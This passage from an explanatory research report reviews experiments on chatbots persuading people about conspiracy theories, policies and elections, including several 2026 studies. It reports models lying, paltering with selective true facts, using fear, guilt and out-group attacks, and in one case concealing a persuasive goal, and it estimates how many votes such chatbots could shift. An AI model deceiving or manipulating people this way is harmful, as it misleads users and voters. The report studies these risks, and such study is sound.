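In the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint to the standard GPT-4o's prompt, instructing it to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the theory it was promoting was false. Promotion now raised belief by less than 5 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11.

To see how the constraint affected accuracy, the researchers scored each claim from 0 to 100 with an automated check much like the one in the political experiments.

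| Version of GPT-4o | Average score when promoting | Average score when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, allowed to lie | 70 | 79 |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 90 | 91 |

Debunkers in the first two experiments were also free to lie, and 10.0% of the claims from the debunker without safeguards scored below 40, compared with 19.7% when the same model was promoting a theory. When debunkers were no longer allowed to lie, they became more accurate and were not detectably less persuasive. Lying therefore seems to have given no advantage to persuaders with a true case, whereas those with a false case lost well over half their effect when they had to stop.

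Part of that loss came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often opened by promoting the theory, then ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. For the overall rise to come out just under 5 points, the conversations in which the model did promote the theory must have raised belief by about 8:

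0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

Compared with the first experiment, the constraint therefore reduced the effect of promotion by about 9 points. Roughly 5 or 6 of those points were lost because the conversations were less persuasive, and the rest because the model argued the opposite side.

The theories that the model stopped promoting were probably the least defensible, so it is unfair to compare the remaining promoting conversations with all the debunking ones. To correct for this, the researchers generated the reply the model would have given if assigned to the other side, and kept only the theories it would argue both ways. Debunking was still ahead by 3.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1, so its advantage among these theories could be very small.

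When told to be accurate, GPT-4o mostly avoided false claims. A model that hallucinates couldn't follow that instruction, because it doesn't represent its false claims as false. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's earlier falsehoods were at least partly deliberate, which suggests deception in this report's terms. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the model what it believed about particular claims, and an instruction to be accurate may make a model drop doubtful claims as well as those it can identify as false.

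The same sentence can't be expected to restrain every system. A similar instruction didn't restrain Wei and colleagues' prosecutors once training rewarded them for changing beliefs, and the GPT-4o in this experiment hadn't had such training. An operator who wants to mislead people can also leave the sentence out.

### True claims and a false conclusion

Under the truth constraint, the model's claims were almost equally accurate whether it was promoting a conspiracy theory or debunking it. The accuracy scores were 90 and 91, so a fact-checker couldn't have used them to tell which set of conversations was moving people towards conspiracy theories. The researchers attribute the remaining effect to paltering, in which the model picked out suggestive facts, left out their context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

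For example, burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel, but a model promoting a theory about 9/11 can mislead people with this fact by leaving out that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts.

A little arithmetic shows how selection can mislead, and why a ban on lying hurts the false side more. Suppose that 20 facts bear on a theory, 3 in favour and 17 against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the theory is true, and each fact against halves them. Someone who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and hears only the three facts in favour should go to

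1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%

if they take those facts to be the whole story. Hearing all 20 would bring the odds down to 1 in 16,384. Without lies, the promoter has three things to say and the debunker has 17, so the debunker barely notices the constraint. But three true facts can still do a good deal of damage to someone who doesn't know about the other 17.

The experiments offer some direct evidence that promotion didn't depend on falsehoods. In the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points with the version without safeguards, 9.7 with the standard one and 8.2 under the truth constraint. The version without safeguards averaged 13.6 points across all its promoting conversations, so its more accurate ones seem to have been about as persuasive as the others.

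A weakness of this comparison is that accuracy varied with the topic. A model can make more true claims about a theory that has some well-documented facts behind it, and such a theory may also be easier to believe. A better test would hold the theory fixed and randomly assign how many of the claims about it were false. The constrained model also made a few false claims, which may have contributed to its persuasive effect.

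Still, the result is close to what theory predicts when only false claims are penalised. The constraint made individual statements much more accurate and reduced the harm to people's beliefs, but did not eliminate it. Listeners are unlikely to prevent the remaining harm themselves, since they hardly noticed even plainly inaccurate claims in the political experiments.

### Which models agreed to promote conspiracies

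The researchers also compared four newer models with their standard safeguards in place, again allowing them to lie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while the other three complied. Overall, they still found no consistent advantage for truth.

GPT-5.2 is evidence that a developer can build a capable model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories. But it is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later releases may not refuse. A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may also still work for a campaign. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the later GPT-5.6-terra argued for assigned political positions while following an instruction to conceal its goal. An operator who meets a refusal can also change models, which would have been easy when three of four were willing to promote conspiracy theories.

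The refusals also make results like these harder to interpret. If a model declines to promote the most absurd theories but agrees to promote the plausible ones, its attempts at promotion will look more effective than if it had promoted them all. The researchers therefore measured willingness to persuade separately from success at it.

### Corrections, and what people would post

Everyone who had talked to a promoting model in the first three experiments then received a correction. They read a page explaining that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and took a quiz to check that they had understood this. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, then rebutted the false claims in detail. Participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

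So the damage was reversible, at least under these conditions, which were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from the people running the experiment, and the chatbot delivering it could address what each person had heard. A voter who had talked to a campaign chatbot would normally get a general fact-check, if anything, days later and from a source they might not trust. The participants had also just learned that the first AI was set up to mislead them, which could have lowered their belief even without the rebuttals. No group received only the warning, so the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the rebuttals.

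Correcting everyone immediately was ethical, but it means nobody knows how long the promoted beliefs would have lasted. More is known about how long debunking lasts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. If promoted beliefs faded faster than that, true claims would have an advantage that a survey taken right after the conversation can't detect.

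Truth had a clear advantage in sharing. When participants composed mock social media posts, debunking had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while promotion had little effect, even though the two had changed private belief by similar amounts.

One possible explanation is that people need to be surer of a claim to say it in public, where being wrong can embarrass them, than to privately think it likely. Someone who goes from 50 to 64 on the belief scale may still not be sure enough to post about it. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs planted by a chatbot will spread less than the chatbot's effect on belief would suggest. That would protect people who never talked to the chatbot. It would offer less protection in an election, because votes are secret and so carry no risk of embarrassment.

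### Manipulative tactics on policy questions

When neither side of an issue is simply false, a campaign has to decide whether manipulation would persuade people better than ordinary argument. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues help answer this because they compared a model told to manipulate people with one given the same goal but told not to deceive them.

Of the 10,101 participants, 3,603 considered a public policy. The American policies included work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Indian policies included replacing farm subsidies with cash payments. The other participants chose between two fictional investment funds or between two fictional health supplements. In each of these three groups, about a third read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

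Among people who initially opposed the promoted side, the researchers counted how many crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among everyone else, they counted how many moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. They also asked people to sign a petition and to donate part of a roughly $3 bonus to a campaign group. Participants believed the petition and the donation were real.

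| Outcome on public policy | Cards | Model with the goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed to the promoted side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. With the goal-only model, 232 people crossed over and 276 didn't, for odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 crossed over and 379 didn't, for odds of 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The odds ratio against the cards for the model told to manipulate was 2.10. Both versions of the model beat the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance.

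The instruction to manipulate made the model use manipulative tactics more often, but it made no statistically significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Another model searched the replies for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the goal-only model.

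The experiment was too small to rule out that the two versions differed little in effect. The counts of people who crossed over imply a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +10. A campaign would be pleased with a gain in the upper part of that range. The goal-only model also used some of the manipulative tactics without being told to.

Manipulation had some added effect in the other domains. On health supplements, 55% of people crossed over after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the goal-only model and 46% for the cards. On investments, manipulation helped to strengthen existing preferences (49% compared with 42%) but made no clear difference to how many people switched funds.

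The health result may partly reflect the chatbot's poor performance. Participants rated the goal-only health chatbot 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.32 for its policy counterpart, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions. The supplements were invented, so it also had no true facts about them to add. The funds were invented too, but the goal-only model did very well with them, perhaps because general arguments about risk and return apply to any fund. If the health chatbot did badly because it lacked material, manipulation would be most useful to a persuader that has no more honest arguments to make.

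### Why more manipulation needn't mean more success

The results for individual tactics were similarly mixed. People were less likely to change their belief when the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change it when the model disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them, such as the news media. No tactic was significantly associated with signing or donating.

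These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. A model might use fear or guilt when someone is already resisting, and the tactic would then look ineffective because those people are hard to persuade. But if appeals to guilt do put listeners off, a system trained to change beliefs should learn to stop using them. Optimising for influence would then remove the manipulation that fails and keep whatever works, including, on this evidence, attacks on opponents and on sources that might correct the system.

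The count of tactics is also imprecise. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on harder ones, which human raters also disagreed about. When a model played the participants, the rates of manipulation rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without. A developer who tested a system only on simulated users would therefore have overestimated how often it manipulates people.

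Results also varied by country. On policy questions, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to sign petitions and donate, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one country or domain may not hold in another, and that developers should measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works.

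Most of the eight tactics are forms of pressure, and only false promises and invented dangers directly involve saying something untrue. The researchers also didn't fact-check the conversations. Their policy result is therefore evidence that a persuader doesn't need fear, guilt or false urgency. It is much weaker evidence that a persuader doesn't need invented statistics, which the count didn't include.

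### Whether truth has a natural advantage

In the conspiracy experiments, when the models could lie, people moved towards false conclusions about as readily as towards true ones. This is evidence against the usual reason for expecting truth to win, which is that people find true claims more convincing, perhaps because they fit better with everything else they know.

In the third experiment, arguing for true conclusions worked better than arguing for false ones. This was because a persuader limited to accurate claims has more evidence to use for a true conclusion.

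Together, the conspiracy and policy results seem to show that how much persuasiveness is lost by being honest depends roughly on how much true evidence is available for the conclusion. Debunkers of conspiracy theories lost no measurable persuasiveness when they gave up lying, while promoters lost a lot. On policy questions, a model told not to deceive did about as well as one told to manipulate. This is good news for honest campaigns, but it gives campaigns with a false message a strong reason not to limit themselves to true claims.

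The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The first three conspiracy experiments all used versions of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model with access to more facts might be better at misleading people with true statements, and so lose less persuasiveness when it has to be truthful. It might equally argue against a false theory more often, as GPT-4o did in some conversations. The researchers' comparison of newer models allowed lying, so we can't tell from it which is more likely.

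### How far conspiracy theories resemble political claims

Conspiracy theories are unusually easy to debunk. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who co-wrote the 2024 study, told The Wall Street Journal that they are "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most are implausible and make little sense next to the true account. They are also old. People have spent decades collecting evidence against the best-known theories about Kennedy's death, for example, and a model can draw on all of it. A chatbot would have much less to cite against a rumour that began yesterday about a candidate for governor.

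The topics weren't all clearly false either. The screening accepted anything that people would ordinarily call a conspiracy theory, including cover-ups and sightings of mythical animals. Serious researchers still disagree about some theories of the origin of COVID-19, so it isn't obvious that moving someone towards one misleads them. Including such cases would tend to make promotion look more successful at spreading falsehood than it was.

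Participants had also chosen a theory they were unsure about. Many voters are sure of their political views, and party loyalty gives them a reason to resist persuasion. The 13.6-point rise is therefore a poor forecast of how far a chatbot could move a committed partisan towards a false claim about the other side. It may be a better guide to questions where people have no settled view, such as a local candidate's record or an unfamiliar ballot measure.

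On many political questions, the evidence is more evenly balanced than it is for conspiracy theories. If 10 of the 20 facts in the earlier example favoured each side, two truthful persuaders would have equally good material, and each could leave a listener with a badly lopsided picture. Requiring a campaign to be truthful on such questions would make it only slightly less persuasive, but it would also do little to stop the campaign from misleading people.

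The tax plan involves both kinds of claim. A campaign that had to be accurate would find it hard to defend the invented $2,400 bill because, as with a conspiracy theory, few facts support it. It could still argue almost as effectively as before that the plan is bad for the state, because there is true evidence on both sides of that question.

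## Experiments on voters, and what they imply for election results

People can change their view of a policy without changing their vote. Voters in a national election usually know a good deal about the main candidates, and many have supported the same party for years. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could still sway them. The study covered 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election.

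### Three rounds with a partisan chatbot

Participants first picked the policy that mattered most to them and explained why. (Half of the Americans picked a personal quality instead, such as integrity.) They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates, chosen at random. The standard prompt stated which candidate the participant preferred and instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based. The American chatbots also had to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference.

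The experiments show how ordinary models, which were not trained to win votes, behave when prompted both to influence voters and to give facts. A system trained only to win votes might behave differently.

According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the instructions to American participants described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and the researchers explained its real task only in the debriefing. This could have made a big difference to the results, because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading the chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

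### Effects on support and on stated votes

Before and after the conversation, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other), and named the candidate they would vote for that day. The table compares people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt.

| Election | Gap in support (points) | Gap in stated vote (pp) |
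|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, run-off | – | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

Each chatbot accounts for only about half of the gap in support. In Canada, for example, the chatbot promoting the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one promoting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. Press reports of a 10-point shift refer to people who initially opposed the promoted candidate, who moved further than average.

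The American effects were much smaller. About 2 more people in every 100 said they would vote for Kamala Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 more in every 100 said they would vote for Donald Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* concludes that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told the magazine that the chatbot changes "how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate but not your view of your own candidate.

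In their published replies to *Nature*'s referees (*Peer Review File*, 2025), the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. A referee wondered whether the number of parties mattered. Both explanations seem plausible, but three countries are too few to separate them.

An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised and regulated some psychedelic drugs fits the idea that people are easier to persuade when they know less. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot argued for "no". Even strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive than similar people in a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. The second estimate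 comes from only 99 people and has a 95% interval of 6 to 24 points.

These results are all answers to survey questions. The researchers debriefed participants before the elections to avoid influencing real votes, so the study can't show how anyone voted.

### How much lasted

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect on support remained. To get this figure, they fitted

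(t₂ − t₀) = a + b × (t₁ − t₀) + c × t₀

where t₀ is a person's answer before the conversation, t₁ the answer just after it and t₂ the answer at follow-up. If all of the change lasted, b would be 1, and if none did, it would be 0. The estimate was 0.34.

This method treats any change between the first two answers as an effect of the conversation, but people's answers also vary at random. Suppose someone's settled view is 60, but they put the slider at 55 the first time and at 60 the next two times. The data would show a 5-point change that lasted in full, even though the chatbot had no effect. Controlling for t₀ doesn't solve this, because the second answer still adds information about the person's settled view. Lin and colleagues defend the method with simulations, but the simulations leave out this random variation in the first two answers.

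Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem. In that comparison, about 26% of the original effect on support remained, though the true figure could be zero. Stated votes for Harris were still 3.0 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.5, while the corresponding figure for Trump was 0.0. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to establish how much.

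### Taking away the facts

In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots had instructions not to use facts or evidence. With those instructions, the gap in support between voters who talked to opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, had no detectable effect overall and moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

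By contrast, telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the participant made no clear difference, and neither did replacing the detailed advice on how to persuade with a simple instruction to persuade.

The researchers conclude that facts and evidence are central to how these chatbots persuade. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but besides facts, the prompt also forbade rationality, critical thinking and counter-evidence, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a ban on facts may make a model worse at the whole task. Their own experiments instead asked models for more information, and found no overall benefit. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot that already cites plenty of evidence may gain nothing by citing more, even if one that can't mention a candidate's record has little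 to say.

### Why the errors leaned to one side

In all three countries, the chatbots for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims, but the gap was large only in the United States. Lin and colleagues used a Perplexity model with web search to score the accuracy of statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot averaged 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The difference was about 6 points in Poland and, with the standard prompt, about 2 in Canada.

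When the researchers gave 12 other models the opening messages of 400 participants, the American gap appeared again, with pro-Trump replies scoring much lower. In the original conversations, though, the gap was widest in the first reply, at about 35 points, and had shrunk to under 10 by the last.

Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compares the pattern to a finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, written for Cornell University). If models learn from what people post, they could reproduce the imbalance. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), two political scientists who refereed the paper, likewise suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know".

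Nobody tested this explanation by changing the training data. The size of the American gap suggests that much of it has to do with these two candidates rather than with left and right in general. On the psychedelics measure, the two sides were about equally accurate.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the Perplexity model marked statements down for being one-sided as well as for being false. One pro-Trump chatbot told the story of a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had used a voucher to attend a private school. The published explanation for the statement's score of 20 cites missing criticism of school choice and doesn't mention whether the woman exists. Praise for Harris's transparency scored 0, partly for being subjective.

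Lin and colleagues checked the scorer in two ways. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, which was closer than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. A politically balanced group of 801 people also tended to agree with its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements. This makes a simple partisan bias in the scorer less likely. However, the people saw each verdict before judging it, and news articles are easier to check than praise for a candidate.

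Their errors did not make the less accurate chatbots more persuasive. The researchers note in their replies to the referees that the pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and that conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. Since the chatbots were prompted to use facts, these errors look more like hallucination than deception. But unlike an assistant's scattered mistakes, they all favoured the candidate the chatbot was promoting. If both campaigns had used the same model in 2024, with the same honest instructions, one side's voters would still have heard more falsehoods than the other's.

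### Chatbots against advertisements

The most quoted comparison from the American experiment is that the chatbot was about four times as effective as advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Waldron bases this on a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters who discussed policy. (Science News attributes a shift of almost 4 points to Harris voters instead. The regression results fit Waldron's version better, because the gap between the two chatbots was wider among people who leant towards Trump.)

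That comparison sets one of the chatbot's best results against those of advertisements tested years earlier on other people. The researchers were more cautious in their replies to the referees, writing that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the presidential race.

Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their March 2026 benchmark. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, or an unrelated video. On the issue of college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots' effect was about one and a half times the advocate's.

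The researchers had planned the same test for the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They instead used an estimate of 9.7 percentage points from one of their earlier studies and adjusted it to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points larger than the adjusted estimate and 3.9 points larger than the original one.

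A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people but did not compare them with an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The only direct comparison with an advertisement therefore covers one issue and uses models from mid-2025. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments.

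Earlier models did no better than advertisements in the same team's 2025 study, which suggests that chatbots became more effective than advertisements as they improved. However, some of the difference could come from the longer time people spend reading a chatbot's messages. The typical chatbot in August wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and nobody tested an advertisement of the same length. The extra time helps a campaign only if people will stay for the whole conversation.

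### Getting people to act

Agreement is only useful to a campaign if people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both agreement and action in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

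The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8p, which people gave out of a small bonus.

But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not tend to be the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero.

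This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because there are so few versions to compare. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and a wider one for the second. The results for the information prompt are more convincing. In the first experiment, it had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing (12 points versus 13). In the second experiment, it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

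Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. The closest equivalent of the 19.7-point effect in an election is therefore a change in turnout, and the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of how many voters would switch sides.

Lin and colleagues also asked about turnout. Talking to a chatbot that backed their own candidate raised American supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. At least half had said at the start that they were 100% certain to vote, which limited how far the average could rise. The chatbots' arguments for staying at home had no detectable effect on supporters of the opposing candidate.

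The petition results also complicate the link between persuasion and falsehood. In the large British experiments on policy, models made more false claims when pushed to make more claims. If claims don't get people to act, training on signatures or turnout would give a system less reward for making many of them. The system might instead learn to get small commitments from people or make them imagine regretting inaction. Both strategies were among those tested, and neither requires a false statement, though either could put people under pressure.

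### From conversations to votes

A rough calculation can connect these experiments to an election result. Every number in it is an assumption. Suppose 1,000,000 people vote, a campaign's chatbot talks to 30,000 of them, and 2 in every 100 switch to its candidate. That is 600 switches. Each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin between the candidates changes by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. In general,

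change in margin = 2 × r × s × k

where r is the share of voters reached, s is the share of those who switch, and k is the share of the effect that is left on polling day. If the conversations take place many months early and only 14% of the effect survives, as in the follow-up to the contest with human persuaders, the campaign keeps 84 switches and the margin changes by 0.017 points.

| Assumed situation | Voters reached | Switches per 100 | Effect left | Net switches | Change in margin (pp) |
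|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final days | 30,000 | 2 | 100% | 600 | 0.12 |
| A month or so early | 30,000 | 2 | 34% | 204 | 0.04 |
| Many months early | 30,000 | 2 | 14% | 84 | 0.017 |
| Final days, ten times the reach | 300,000 | 2 | 100% | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| Final days, little-known candidates | 30,000 | 6 | 100% | 1,800 | 0.36 |
| Final days, rival reaches 20,000 | 30,000 | 2 | 100% | 200 | 0.04 |

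Timing and reach matter more here than small improvements in the chatbot. Making it 10% more persuasive would add 60 switches in the first case, while moving the same conversations from many months before the election to the final days would add 516. A rival with an equally good system and equal reach would cancel the effect.

The assumption of 2 full switches per 100 conversations is somewhat high for a race like the American one. Some people who move towards a candidate were previously undecided, planning not to vote or supporting a third party, so each of them changes the margin by one vote instead of two. The two American gaps in stated vote, 3.1 and 2.2, add up to 5.3. Splitting that between the two chatbots gives about 2.6 votes of margin per 100 conversations, compared with 4 for two full switches. 30,000 conversations would then change the margin by about 0.08 points, or by about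 0.27 points using the Canadian figures.

To overturn a margin of 0.1 points, the campaign needs 500 voters to switch. At 2 switches per 100 conversations, that takes 25,000 conversations in the final days, or nearly 180,000 many months earlier if only 14% of the effect lasts. To overturn a margin of 1 point, it would have to talk to a quarter of all voters in the final days. Many months earlier, if so little of the effect lasted, even talking to every voter wouldn't be enough.

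Nawrocki won the real Polish run-off by about 1.8 points. Based on the experiment's run-off figures, 100 conversations would shift the margin by about 12 votes, so a chatbot for his opponent would have needed to talk to roughly one voter in seven just before the vote to erase that lead. Even this assumes that people vote as they tell researchers they will, and that Nawrocki's side doesn't respond.

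All 30,000 people hear the chatbot's claims, including the 29,400 who don't switch. If each conversation contains one inaccurate claim, which was about average in the British policy experiments, the campaign spreads 50 inaccurate claims for every vote it gains. Thousands of voters could end up believing something false even if the election result stays the same.

### Whether that could change a result

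Political scientists have long doubted that campaigns change many votes. In *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on doorstep visits, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They did find effects when campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but these faded. Vargiu and Nai, who cite the review, put the realistic effect of political advertising at under one percentage point.

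Most of the chatbot results come from surveys taken minutes after a conversation, so they resemble the early, quickly measured effects that Kalla and Broockman describe. Paid survey participants hear only the chatbot, whereas voters close to an election also hear from the other side, friends and the news, and party loyalty gives them a reason to return to their original choice.

Advertisements give some idea of how much a survey can overstate an effect. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a video of less than a minute raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points. No campaign could expect the video to raise support that much among everyone who saw it on television, or the increase to last until polling day. If chatbots are one and a half times as effective as advertisements, both in surveys and outside them, and an advertisement wins half a vote per 100 viewers, a chatbot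 would win three-quarters of a vote per 100 conversations. The 600 switches would fall to 225, and the change in margin to 0.045 points. These figures are also assumptions, and opinions on a policy are easier to change than votes.

The estimate of zero may not hold for chatbots, though. None of the experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed used one, and a system that answers each voter's objections differs from a leaflet or a short script. Their estimate also concerns general elections, in which most voters can rely on party labels. Voters have less guidance in a primary, a referendum or a contest between unknown local candidates, and the psychedelics experiment suggests that opinions can change a lot in such cases. Kalla and Broockman did find some persuasion when campaigns invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters and the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions.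 A chatbot could make it cheaper to identify those voters, because it can ask people where they stand.

An average effect of zero is also compatible with effects large enough to decide a very close race. If a campaign shifted the margin by 0.12 points, no poll could detect the change, and it would alter the result only if the campaign had been losing by less than that, for example by 0.1 points.

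Cost is unlikely to stop campaigns from using chatbots to persuade voters. In their 2025 study of how much persuasive chatbots threaten democracies, Chen, Kalla and others estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. Persuading 600 voters would therefore cost a campaign roughly $29,000 to $44,000. The same study found traditional methods much easier to scale up, because a campaign with more money can buy more advertising slots but can't buy people's willingness to talk to a chatbot.

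David Rand, a senior researcher on the *Nature* study, also told Waldron that chatbots work only if people engage with them, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is the main obstacle. In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues say that supporters of the other side, who moved the most, would be especially hard to attract. A campaign chatbot on a party's website would probably talk mostly to people who already support the party. It might raise turnout among them, which gains one vote per person, but it would have few opponents to convert.

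On this evidence, a single campaign's chatbot is very unlikely to decide a national general election that isn't extremely close. It is more likely to decide a low-profile contest, where opinions are weaker and 30,000 conversations could reach a much larger share of voters.

Unlike a campaign, whoever controls a popular assistant can reach people who use it for reasons other than politics. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of such a system could use it for mass persuasion. Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion, with only about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. But if an assistant reached 600,000 of the 1,000,000 voters and switched 2 in every 1,000 of those voters, a tenth of the rate assumed for the campaign, 1,200 people would switch and the margin would change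 by 0.24 points. That is twice the change the campaign achieved with 30,000 people who had agreed to talk about politics.

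## What has been observed in real campaigns and elections

The calculation above assumed that a campaign's chatbot talks to 30,000 people. Vector Political is an American firm that runs AI text conversations for campaigns. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, counted 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations across its clients in 2026 up to July (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

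Real deployments differ mainly in what the operator wants from the system. Some campaigns openly use chatbots to win votes or learn what voters care about, while covert operators hide who is behind the messages. Many voters also discuss elections with an ordinary assistant that nobody has instructed to persuade them, and people can easily mistake its errors for persuasion.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

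CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI texting systems as language models given campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The systems record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use the technology, says a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the recipient replies.

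Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that the campaign used chatbots to make people feel "seen and listened to". Santalucia also describes Vector's product as a way of listening. But Javaid reports that campaigns use the information the bots collect to shape later messages, so even a chatbot used only for listening can help with persuasion. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos, another vendor, takes a more direct approach, sending mass texts in the hope of starting conversations that win support for a candidate.

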